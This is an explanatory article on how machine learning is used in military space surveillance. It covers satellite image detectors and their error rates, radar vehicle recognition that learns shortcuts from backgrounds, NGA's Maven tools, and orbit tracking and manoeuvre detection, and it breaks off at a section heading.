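# Machine learning in military space surveillance and reconnaissance: threat detection and the risk of over-reliance

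## What military satellites and space sensors watch, and where machine learning comes in

Military space surveillance and reconnaissance is the gathering of information from satellites and about satellites. Reconnaissance was among the earliest US uses of space technology. Air University's *AU 18 Space Primer* (2023), a textbook for US officers, reports that more than three dozen countries and international organisations now operate imaging satellites. Their sensors produce more pictures, echoes and radio intercepts than people can examine. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, therefore does a growing share of the initial examination.

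Much of this work involves watching Earth from orbit for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary. The tasks range from counting aircraft on a runway to warning of a missile launch. Other sensors, most of them on the ground, watch space. They contribute to space situational awareness, which is the knowledge of what is in orbit, where it is going, what it is doing and whether it is a danger. The US military now prefers the term "space domain awareness", which puts more emphasis on satellite operators' intentions.

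The U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 3-100, Space Domain Awareness* (2023) separates hazards, which arise from natural, neutral or unintentional events, from threats, which arise from intentional ones. On radar, a dead satellite drifting towards a live one (a hazard) can for a while look much like a satellite steered there to do damage (a threat). Aerospace America (2026) reported that Brigadier General Nick Hague of the Space Force told a conference that year that the job had moved from a "traffic management mindset to a warfighting, intelligence mindset".

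### The sensors that look down

Optical satellites record visible light, as a camera does. The detail an analyst can make out depends on the ground sample distance, which is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. A lorry five metres long spans ten pixels at a ground sample distance of half a metre, but fewer than two at three metres. Images with finer detail generally cover a smaller area, and the sensor cannot image the ground through cloud or in darkness.

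A satellite with imaging radar (synthetic aperture radar) sends out radio pulses and records how much energy each patch of ground reflects back. The resulting image looks like a photograph but maps reflected energy, and the radar can produce it at night and through cloud. Infrared sensors record heat, which, according to Air University, lets an analyst tell whether a vehicle is running, a reactor is active or oil is moving through a pipeline. Missile warning systems also use infrared satellites to detect the heat of a launch, then calculate a probable impact point.

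Signals satellites collect radio emissions from radars and communications. A single intercept generally gives the transmitter's direction but not its distance, so analysts combine bearings from several places to locate it.

Each satellite's orbit limits what it can observe. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it can monitor a large part of the globe continuously. Satellites in lower orbits capture far more detail, but they can view a given place for only a few minutes per pass, so someone has to choose which places to observe. The Space Force is also developing satellites to track aircraft in flight, with AI software on the ground to filter the data, according to Chomsky (2026) in *U.S. Space Force expands space-based airborne tracking program to strengthen battlefield surveillance*.

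### The sensors that look at space, and the catalogue they feed

A ground radar sends out a signal and times the echo, which gives an object's distance and direction and usually the speed at which the distance is changing. It works day and night and through cloud. Its range is limited because the signal spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo sixteen times weaker. Telescopes use sunlight reflected by the object, which becomes only four times weaker when the distance doubles, and they make many of the observations above 10,000 kilometres. They measure direction very accurately but give almost no information about distance, so working out an orbit requires either a long series of observations or a second telescope somewhere else.

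The Space Force's deep-space telescopes find satellites by turning with the stars while a camera takes a rapid series of pictures. A computer overlays the pictures and erases everything that stayed in the same place, leaving short streaks that are objects in orbit. This software is a detector, a program that marks where something is in the data, and it does not need machine learning.

Passive radio receivers and sensors in orbit fill gaps in coverage. The receivers work out a satellite's position in any weather by comparing the arrival times or frequencies of its transmissions. They cannot track debris, which transmits nothing, or a satellite whose operator has switched off its transmitter. The sensors in orbit include the American GSSAP satellites, which operate near the geosynchronous belt and can move close to an object to inspect it. A deliberate approach by one satellite to another is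 called a rendezvous and proximity operation (RPO), and it might also be the first step in an attack.

Because no sensor network can watch every object all the time, the US Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron keeps a catalogue of objects in orbit. For each object, the catalogue holds an element set, which contains an identity, numbers that describe the orbit's size, shape and orientation, and an allowance for atmospheric drag. The compact public format is the two-line element set (TLE). To keep the catalogue current, the squadron predicts where each object will be, sensors look there, and the new observations refine the recorded orbit. Observations that match nothing in the catalogue become "uncorrelated tracks", which may come from new debris, an unannounced launch, or a known satellite that has changed its orbit since it was last observed.

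The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reported about 15,800 working satellites on 2 November 2026 and about 47,360 objects that surveillance networks regularly track, up from about 11,000 and 40,000 in its report of the previous year (ESA, 2025). *Satellite statistics*, an independent count by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell (2026), listed 16,810 active satellites on 17 September, 11,114 of them in SpaceX's Starlink internet network, but only 34,641 catalogued objects in all. Part of the gap between the two totals may come from objects that the US network tracks too imprecisely to publish. ESA estimates from a statistical model that 68,450 objects larger than ten centimetres are in orbit, so more than 20,000 of them are in no catalogue.

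The catalogue may not have an object's current position either. Breaking Defense's *Beyond 'potpourri' of sensors* (2025) quotes General Chance Saltzman, then the Space Force's chief, on the service's "lost list" of objects it can no longer find. Saltzman said that a position several days old was a problem, and that the service could not be satisfied with taking hours to detect activity in orbit, or weeks and months to characterise it fully.

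### More data than people can read

The squadron's new software, ATLAS, generated more than 22.4 million element sets in about its first six months of operation, Ayre reports in *ATLAS*. That averages two or three a day for each tracked object in ESA's count. The Space Force issued six or seven warnings of satellite manoeuvres a month in its early days and about 11,000 a month by May 2024, according to the service's intelligence chief in Breaking Defense (2024). More frequent manoeuvres explain only part of the rise, because the number of sensors feeding the system also grew from a few dozen to 600 over that period.

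The broadest figure for imagery comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures for the US military. Its deputy director testified to Congress that one web service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users in 2025 (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). That figure counts deliveries, so it presumably includes popular images many times. A narrower figure covers incoming images. Companies supplied NGA with 50,000 raw optical images a week, of which analysts used 10,000 (Defense Daily, *10,000 "Operationally Relevant" Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week*).

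At five minutes an image, 50,000 images would occupy about a hundred analysts full time, which an agency of 15,000 people could manage. But five minutes is not enough to count every vehicle in a large scene and compare the result with all the earlier pictures of the same place, and the figure leaves out government satellites and radar. It will also soon be out of date. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, testimony by the NGA's director, expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The National Reconnaissance Office's *AI revolutionizing NRO's delivery of space-based capabilities critical to national security* (2026) reports that the office, which runs the US spy satellites, has launched more than 200 new ones and expects growth beyond what human operators can manage. Bredenkamp was defending a budget that pays for AI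 tools, but the increase in satellites also suggests that the volume of data will grow.

Markham estimates that automated tools already do about 30 percent of the NGA's basic analytic work. The agency's image-recognition programme, NGA Maven, produces millions of detections. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, as its platform for merging intelligence and managing targets. Commands in the field told the agency that NGA Maven had cut the time to find an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases, but Markham gives no error rates.

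### Learning from labels, and learning what is normal

Most image detectors come from supervised learning. People first label the objects in thousands of images, marking one box as a tank and another as a bus. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which start out arbitrary. A training program feeds in an image, compares the model's output with the human label, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the formula gives the right label for most of the training images. Engineers then test it on images they held back, because a model can fit its training set closely and still fail on new images. The NGA's then director used the terms "inference" for running the finished model on new data and "detections" for its results in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*.

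The method needs many labelled examples of what it is meant to find. Plenty exist for tanks and ships, but few or none for attacks on satellites, because any given kind of attack has happened only a few times, if at all.

Anomaly detection works around the shortage by training only on normal data. For example, a communications satellite might fire its thrusters every two weeks to hold its position. A model can learn from a few years of the satellite's history to predict the next observation. The prediction error stays small while the satellite keeps to its routine, but jumps if the satellite drifts towards a neighbour. When the error passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. In Space Force doctrine, this routine is called a "pattern of life", and a departure from it is grounds for a warning.

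Physics can predict the path of a drifting object well, but not when an operator will fire an engine. Machine learning can help predict these manoeuvres from past behaviour. In 2025 the U.S. Space Force issued a call for research proposals, *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)*, whose goals included machine learning that detects anomalies and manoeuvres, and ways to cut operators' workload by at least a quarter.

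An anomaly detector learns from normal data, which engineers can also use to measure how often it raises a false alarm. They cannot measure how often it would catch a real event without examples of one. An alert means only that the behaviour was unusual, which a broken thruster or a change of owner can also explain.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model searches satellite images for missile launchers. It examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The numbers are invented.

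| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless vehicle | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate**, how common the real thing is among all cases: 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.
- **Recall**, the share of real cases that the model flags: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- **False-alarm rate**, the share of harmless cases that it flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent.
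- **Precision**, the share of flagged cases that are real: 90 of 585, or about 15 percent.

When harmless vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1, even a model that finds nine in ten launchers and wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless vehicles will be wrong in more than five of every six flags.

Most models output a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also flags more buses by mistake. AUROC is a common measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random real case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the model in the table gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be 0.925, with ties counted as half. AUROC can be this high even when most flags are false because it does not depend on the base rate.

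Bayes' rule does. In its odds form it reads:

odds that a flagged case is real = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds of a launcher before the flag are 1 to 99, and recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Multiplying them gives odds of 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is the same 15 percent probability. If launchers were ten times rarer, the odds after a flag would be 18 to 999, and fewer than one flag in fifty would be real. Engineers would then have to bring the false-alarm rate below one in a thousand, with recall unchanged, to make a flag as likely right as wrong.

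The rule also applies when a second sensor flags the same vehicle. If that sensor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the odds multiply by 18 again, to 36 to 11, or a probability of about 77 percent. The second flag adds no evidence if both sensors rely on the same mistaken database entry.

### From sensor to decision

Sensor data goes through several steps before anyone acts on it. A telescope records light, and a detector marks a streak in the image. Software links the streak to others from the same night that appear to belong to one moving object. The linked series and its estimated path are called a track. If the track matches a catalogued satellite, the catalogue provides a name and an owner. Data fusion then combines these results with data on the same object from radar, radio receivers and intelligence files to produce one estimate. Objects on the ground are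 identified in much the same way. A detector marks a vehicle in an image, later images show where it went, and a radio intercept from the same spot suggests what it is.

In the warning stage that follows, operators and intelligence analysts compare the merged picture with profiles of known threats. According to Air University, US Space Command gives one of three answers about a suspicious event in orbit. "No" means no attack has occurred or is under way. "Yes" means all sources confirm an attack. "Concern" means something is happening that needs further assessment, and it comes with suggested precautions. A commander then decides whether to move a satellite, wait or respond in some other way.

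Each step works on the previous step's output and seldom on the raw data. A wrong label in the first image can reach the commander as a named symbol on a map, with no indication of how uncertain the label was. In a decision-support system, software analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person formally decides. The safety of such a system depends heavily on whether that person can catch the error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag, makes errors harder to catch, as does a queue of 11,000 alerts a month.

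## Finding and naming objects in satellite images

An object detector takes a satellite image and produces a list of detections. Each entry gives a box on the image, a class such as "ship" or "lorry", and a score between 0 and 1. Later steps, including merging detections with other sources, start from that list, so an object missing from it may never come to anyone's attention.

### One image through a detector

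A satellite image of an area six kilometres square, at 30 centimetres per pixel, is 20,000 pixels on each side, or 400 million pixels. A military vehicle seven metres long would span about 23 of them. Detectors usually work on inputs of one or two thousand pixels a side, because larger ones exhaust the processor's memory. Shrinking the whole image to 1,024 pixels a side would reduce the vehicle's length to about one pixel, so the software cuts the image into tiles. *Pixel-level Quality Assessment for Oriented Object Detection* (2025) uses the common setting of 1,024-pixel tiles that overlap by 200 pixels, which would divide this image into 625 tiles.

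Because the tiles overlap, a vehicle on the edge of one appears whole in the next. This works for objects up to 200 pixels long, or 60 metres at this resolution. A longer ship may be cut off in every tile. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) notes that smaller tiles make such clipping more likely.

Each tile then goes through a neural network. The early layers multiply small patches of pixels by learned numbers, which produces maps of simple patterns such as edges and corners. Later layers combine these into features for larger shapes, such as a turret or a pair of wings. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family then output a proposed box and a probability for each class at thousands of positions across the tile. At a position over the vehicle, the probabilities might be 0.81 for "tank" and 0.12 for "lorry". Other designs propose boxes first and classify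 their contents in a separate step.

The software usually proposes boxes for the same vehicle at neighbouring positions. It removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box left. This can fail where tiles meet. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object cut by a tile's edge. The box around the fragment overlaps the full box from the next tile by only 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the software keeps both boxes and reports the object twice.

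Their remedy gives less weight to predictions near a tile's edge and combines the evidence from all tiles before finalizing any box. They tested it on DOTA, a public collection of aerial and satellite images several thousand pixels wide. Tiles combined this way scored 4.3 to 5.6 points higher in mean average precision (explained below) than the best result from processing each image whole. On smaller drone photographs, however, detectors trained on the whole image at higher resolution did better than tiles with ordinary duplicate removal.

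Finally, the software drops every box whose score is below a threshold. Even a low error rate can produce many errors over a large area. If one tile in twenty produced a false vehicle, this scene would contain about 31.

### Scoring the boxes

Engineers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

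At 30 centimetres per pixel, the true box around the example vehicle is 23 pixels by 10. If the detector's box is the same size but lies three pixels to the side, the two boxes share 161 of the 299 pixels they cover together. That is an IoU of 0.54, and the detection counts. One more pixel of error lowers the IoU to 0.43, and the box then counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Some researchers lower the cutoff for very small objects because the rule is harsh on them.

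Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's results over all thresholds. Suppose an image contains four tanks and the detector outputs five boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the other two are wrong, so one tank is missed. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed tank counts as zero. AP is the average over the four tanks, which is 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks differ somewhat in how they calculate these averages.

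The number after "AP" gives the IoU cutoff. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5 and AP75 at least 0.75, while AP50:95 averages over ten cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95. The same detector therefore scores much lower on AP50:95 than on AP50. An AP of 78 does not mean that 78 percent of the detector's boxes are right.

### What resolution allows

The seven-metre vehicle covers very different numbers of pixels depending on the ground sample distance.

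| Ground sample distance | Length × width in pixels | Pixels in all | What can usually be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 23 × 10 | about 230 | A vehicle, and often its broad type, such as tank or lorry |
| 1 m | 7 × 3 | 21 | Something the size of a vehicle, and long vehicles from short ones |
| 3 m | 2.3 × 1 | about 2 | Nothing if it is parked, sometimes a vehicle if it is moving |

Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018) measured how detection declines with resolution in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*. They blurred and shrank 30-centimetre images to imitate weaker satellites, then trained a separate detector at each resolution. With an IoU cutoff of 0.25, mAP was 0.53 at 30 centimetres, 0.41 at 1.2 metres, 0.21 at 2.4 metres and 0.11 at 4.8 metres. Detectors have improved since, but the loss of detail explains the fall because the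 scenes were the same at every resolution. Performance was markedly better for objects more than about 20 pixels long. The example vehicle exceeds that length at 30 centimetres but not at one metre.

The same rule of thumb applies to aircraft. *From Pixels to Planes* (Ciolino and Maddox, 2024) found that detecting most aircraft accurately, particularly those with wingspans under 20 metres, requires a resolution of about 0.86 metres per pixel or finer. At that resolution, a 20-metre wingspan covers about 23 pixels.

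*Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) could not detect parked vehicles in images at three metres per pixel. A moving car covers only about two pixels, but it leaves a coloured smear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.28 for moving cars and 0.49 for moving trucks. Its count of moving cars was still 85 percent of the true number. If both figures count individual vehicles, only about 30 percent of the cars it marked were real and it found about 26 percent of the real ones, so false alarms made up for most of the misses. Such images could help to judge how busy a road is, but not to pick out a particular vehicle on it.

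Sharpening satellite images with software can improve object detection, within limits. When Shermeyer and Van Etten used a model to turn images with 30-centimetre resolution into artificial 15-centimetre ones, mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, rose from 0.53 to 0.60. At 1.2 metres and coarser, sharpening made little or no difference with their better detector because the sensor had recorded too little detail.

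### Why overhead images are hard

Most objects in satellite images are tiny, whereas the subject of an ordinary photograph often fills much of the frame. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of 2.56 million labelled objects, of which 62 percent are smaller than 32 pixels across and a quarter are smaller than 16. Average scores can hide poor results on small objects. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) lists results for four earlier detectors on the DIOR-R dataset. Their overall AP50 is between 64 and 66, but they score about 81 on tennis courts and only 43 to 52 on vehicles.

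Objects seen from above can also point in any direction, unlike people in photographs, who stand upright. An upright box around a diagonal ship is mostly water, and it can overlap heavily with the box around a neighbouring ship. If two ships, each 150 metres long and 20 metres wide, are moored side by side on a diagonal with a gap of two metres, their upright boxes have an IoU of 0.61, so duplicate removal with a cutoff of 0.5 would delete one of the boxes. Boxes that turn with the ships would not overlap. Many overhead detectors therefore predict an angle or four corners, a line of work that *OBB-PBD* (2026) traces back to DOTA.

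Crowding can also make a method merge neighbouring objects by mistake, such as vehicles parked in rows at a depot. On drone images, an early setting of Becker and colleagues' method made this mistake and lost 20 to 25 points of recall on objects with another of the same class beside them. A finer setting recovered most of the loss.

Labels are scarce and often incomplete. The first version of the DOTA dataset had 188,282 labelled objects. According to *FGAA-FPN* (2026), the next version used the same images but had 403,318, after adding objects of ten pixels or less and one new class. With the first version, a detector could lose points for finding a tiny vehicle that had not been labelled. Yang and colleagues reused existing public images but had to add or revise more than 90 percent of the bounding boxes, which took over 10,000 hours.

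The shortage is worse for military objects. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested how far public models and civilian data can serve a military task. To make the comparison possible, it put cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class. A good score on that test would show that a model can find vehicles, but not that it can tell a tank from a bus. NGA has chosen to pay for its own labels. In 2024 its director announced a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million, as Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700m data labeling competition* (2024) reported.

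### Recent results and pretraining

*Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* reports an AP50 of 77.7 for its best model on the first version of DOTA. The model was trained and tested on separate images from the DOTA collection. Intelligence agencies more often need a detector that works on images from outside that collection.

Engineers can pretrain a network on a very large and varied archive, then adapt it to a particular task with fewer labels or use it as it is. Yang and colleagues trained their detector, LEVIRDetNet, on 174,488 images in 159 categories, then ran it without further training on nine other benchmarks covering aircraft, vehicles, ships and general objects. It averaged 80.56 points of AP, against 75.54 for the strongest competing model, even though the competitors had trained on each benchmark's own data. The nine benchmarks don't all use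 the same version of AP, and three share image sources with the training set, though not the test images themselves.

LEVIRDetNet has two features that suit intelligence work. It estimates the ground sample distance from the image and adjusts its search to match. Its training labels are also only as specific as the image allows, so a blurred warship may be labeled "ship" rather than as a particular type. A detector trained this way should be less likely to output a precise label that the pixels cannot support. But just over half of its images come from Google and Baidu map services, which tend to select clear daytime views, and military analysts sometimes have to work with images taken in worse conditions.

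### Radar images

Radar images need their own models. They map reflected energy, so a metal corner appears bright and smooth tarmac appears almost black. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark shadow, and grainy noise covers the whole scene. The pattern changes when the vehicle turns or the radar points down at a different angle. Researchers often test recognition separately from detection by giving a model a small cut-out containing one vehicle and scoring only the name it outputs.

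For more than 25 years, the main test of vehicle recognition in radar images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99 percent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined what that score measures by training and testing the same kind of network on whole images, images with the vehicle blanked out, and images with everything except the vehicle blanked out. Shaya also used the larger dataset from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene.

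| Percent named correctly | Whole cut-out | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

When the vehicle was removed from the MSTAR images, the network still named it correctly in almost three-quarters of them. Training and test images of a vehicle show the same patch of ground, so the network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone. This shortcut lowered accuracy in new scenes, where accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya hid the background. Both datasets came from radars on aircraft, so the exact percentages may not apply to satellite images. The shortcut could arise with any sensor if training images of one vehicle type mostly come from one place.

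Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X is a network that learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts. It matched the ordinary network on whole MSTAR cut-outs but scored six points higher on the background alone, at 79.2 percent. In new scenes it scored 16.8 percent. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that filling in hidden parts teaches a network a great deal about terrain.

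The angle at which the radar views the ground matters almost as much as the scene. With the number of training images held fixed, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Shaya also tested an uneven collection, in which most vehicle types had training images at the test angle but a few did not. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the test angle. The network mostly misidentified them as types it had examples of at that angle. An army facing a new enemy vehicle is likely to have a similarly uneven collection, with many images of familiar vehicles and few of the new one.

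### Models that take questions in words

An ordinary detector can output only the classes on its list. Newer models combine image recognition with language, so an analyst can type a description and get a box around the matching object, or type a question and get an answer. *OBB-PBD* extends a model that draws boxes from descriptions, so that the boxes rotate to align with the object. Researchers score such a model by how well its box overlaps the one object described, so the results are not comparable with mAP.

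*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies the idea to military radar images. It pairs each image with a short caption, for example describing the BTR-60 as a wheeled amphibious armoured personnel carrier. For the recognition test, the model is trained on 3,112 images taken at an angle of 17 degrees and tested on 2,778 taken at 15 degrees, which are the standard MSTAR conditions. Shaya's network could name most vehicles under these conditions from the ground around them, so even a near-perfect score would not show that the model had learned to recognise vehicles.

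For now, models built for a fixed list of objects seem the safer choice. Yang and colleagues note that text-prompted detectors are sensitive to the prompt's wording and to the score threshold, and that they struggle with small objects and duplicates in overhead images. In Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, two networks pretrained on pairs of images and text, used without further training, did much worse than ordinary ones. Language models are more appealing for search, where an analyst could look for something that no one had thought to put on the list.

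### Comparing two dates

Change detection finds differences between two images of the same place. It can reveal a fresh crater or a new earthwork even if no detector has a class for it. The software first aligns the images so that each pixel covers the same ground in both, then corrects for differences in brightness, compares the images, and marks areas where the difference exceeds a threshold. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, an alignment error of one metre shifts the image by more than three pixels, which is enough to produce false changes along every roof edge. Shadows, snow, crops and a different viewing angle also produce differences that don't matter to an analyst, so developers train models on pairs of images in which people have marked the changes that do.

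Another way is to run an object detector on the image from each date and compare the lists. This gives a more useful result ("six lorries have left"), but it carries over the errors of both runs. Suppose 40 vehicles stay parked between two images, and the detector has an independent 15 percent chance of missing each one in each image. Each count will average 34, and the two will typically differ by two or three even though no vehicle has moved.

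Damage assessment is a military use of change detection. The US imagery company BlackSky has won research contracts to automate it, according to *ИИ укажет, кого уничтожить первым* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the company's announcement. The planned software will compare images from before and after a strike, find the destruction, and help to judge whether the target still works. Judging whether a target still works is much harder than finding visible damage, because a building can look intact from above but be useless inside, or look damaged and still be usable. BlackSky has not named the customers or given a completion date.

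### Processing on board the satellite

Most satellites send their images to the ground for analysis. A satellite that runs a detector on board can send the detections first. At 12 bits per pixel, the example image is 4.8 gigabits, which takes about ten seconds to send over a link of 500 megabits per second (these equipment figures are invented but plausible). A list of 1,000 detections at 50 bytes each is 12,000 times smaller.

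Ten seconds hardly matter, but the wait for a ground station can. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and if it has just passed its last station, it may have to wait much of that time to send a full image. It can send the short list immediately through a relay satellite, even over a slow link. On-board processing can save an hour or more when no station is in view, but almost nothing when one is. It can also save transmission capacity by discarding pictures of cloud.

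However, the detector must run on the limited power the satellite can spare, which favours smaller models. A recipient who gets only a list of detections also has no picture to check it against. Sending a small cut-out of the image with each important detection would partly fix this. A cut-out of 100 by 100 pixels takes only 120 kilobits and is large enough to show the example vehicle and its surroundings.

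Other delays can be just as long. NGA tested a simpler system for requesting satellite images in two exercises. The time needed to create a request fell from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech by the agency's director at the time. NGA also has a tool called GAMBLER that works on the ground, close to the troops. It runs detectors on drone images, shows the results on handheld devices, and lets users train a model for a new kind of object in hours or days instead of months.

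### How NGA and imagery companies use the models

NGA runs computer vision on new images first, which helps analysts decide which ones to look at. The analysts work out what the objects mean, and NGA stores their observations as structured data and feeds them back into its AI systems. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described this process at a conference in June 2026, as Dille reported for the news site MeriTalk.

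This kind of feedback supplies labels that the agency would otherwise have to buy. But if analysts mostly open images in which the model has found something, they will correct its false alarms far more often than its misses. They could also check a random sample of the remaining images to find out what the model overlooks.

Whitworth said that NGA Maven produced millions of detections a day and had 20,000 active users, and that the delay in running its models had fallen by 80 percent in about a year. In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, he credited computer vision with helping analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. These figures measure volume and speed. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the goals that Maven has helped commands to pursue, but gives no accuracy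 score. The section on misclassification covers Maven's reported accuracy in the field and the effect of camouflage and decoys.

NGA increasingly relies on companies for images and models. Whitworth said 13 firms were supplying data and analysis under a single $200 million contract. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) reported that his successor, Bredenkamp, wants commercial satellites to do the constant global monitoring so that the government can use its own for harder problems. BlackSky is adapting its existing detectors to run inside a customer's closed network. The company advertises images at up to 35 centimetres per pixel that show even individual people. A person seen from above covers only a pixel or two at that resolution, so spotting one presumably depends heavily on the shadow. Antipov adds that trained specialists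 still have to draw the final conclusions.

NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced AI models from scratch, Markham, the deputy director, said in SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). It vets outside models instead. By May 2025 it had accredited two, one of them for Maven, and in 2026 it invited companies to put theirs through a 90-day process. According to NGA, accreditation examines how developers built and tested a model and how robust those methods are. Test results depend heavily on which images are included. In Shaya's radar experiment, the network scored 97 percent on held-out images from the scenes where it was trained, but it named only 23 percent of vehicles correctly in new scenes.

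## Tracking satellites and detecting unusual manoeuvres

Sensors observe most satellites for only a few minutes at a time, often hours apart, so the catalogue relies on calculated orbits. When an operator fires a satellite's engine, the satellite leaves its calculated path. Manoeuvre-detection software has to distinguish this departure from ordinary sensor and prediction errors.

### From scattered observations to an orbit

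Six numbers describe an object's motion at a given moment, three for its position and three for its velocity. If the object is not firing its thrusters, gravity, air drag and sunlight pressure determine the rest of its path. Telescopes do not measure distance, so one short optical track can rarely determine all six numbers, as Mao, Liu and Chen (2025) point out in *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations*. A catalogued object needs less data because the software only has to correct an orbit it already has.

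Software corrects the orbits in a repeating cycle. For each catalogued object that might be in view, it projects the last known orbit forward to the time of a new observation and calculates where the object should appear. The difference between the observed and predicted positions is called the residual. The software then assigns the observation to the object that fits best and adjusts that object's orbit. If no object fits well enough, the observation becomes an uncorrelated track.

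How large a residual is acceptable depends on the uncertainty. In one dimension, the usual measure is the squared residual divided by its variance:

d² = (observed − predicted)² ÷ σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual, which combines the errors of the prediction and the sensor. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.8 km and the sensor 0.6 km. If their errors are independent, the variances add to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so σ is 1 km. A satellite that appears 3 km from its predicted position then has a d² of 9. If the errors follow a bell curve and the satellite has not manoeuvred, a miss at least this large would occur about 0.27 percent of the time, or once in 370 observations.

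For several measurements at once, the formula becomes d² = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and S is a table (the covariance matrix) of their uncertainties and how they vary together. The square root, d, is the Mahalanobis distance. S is needed because a predicted position is usually much less certain along the orbit than across it, so a miss of 3 km may be ordinary along the orbit but remarkable across it. Large values of d² also occur by chance more often in more dimensions. By chance, d² exceeds 9 about 1.1 percent of the time in two dimensions and 2.9 percent in three. When Mao and colleagues check whether two orbits could meet at a point in space, they allow a distance of up to 3.38, or a d² of 11.4, which covers about 99 percent of chance differences.

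If the software accepts the observation, it moves its estimate part of the way towards it. A Kalman filter, a standard method for this, sets the fraction by dividing the prediction's variance by the sum of the prediction's and observation's variances. In the example that is 0.64 ÷ 1, so the estimate moves 1.92 of the 3 km and its standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.48 km. If the satellite has fired its engine, the stated uncertainty still shrinks, even though the filter has averaged a good observation with a prediction based on the old orbit.

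Predictions also become less accurate with time. Two-line element sets (TLEs) don't include accuracy estimates, so Buitrago Montenegro (2026) measured their accuracy for two satellites in low orbit in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*. He predicted each satellite's position from one TLE and compared it with the position in a later one, leaving out periods with manoeuvres. The table gives the distance that 95 percent of the errors stayed below.

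| Days ahead | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE-X36 (km) | 0.31 | 1.04 | 5.49 | 32.1 | 175 |
| Cosmos 2612 (km) | 0.32 | 0.76 | 2.93 | 21.2 | 120 |

Finding a satellite 3 km from its predicted position would be strong evidence of a manoeuvre six hours after its last two-line element set (TLE), but no evidence after a week.

### Statistical tests

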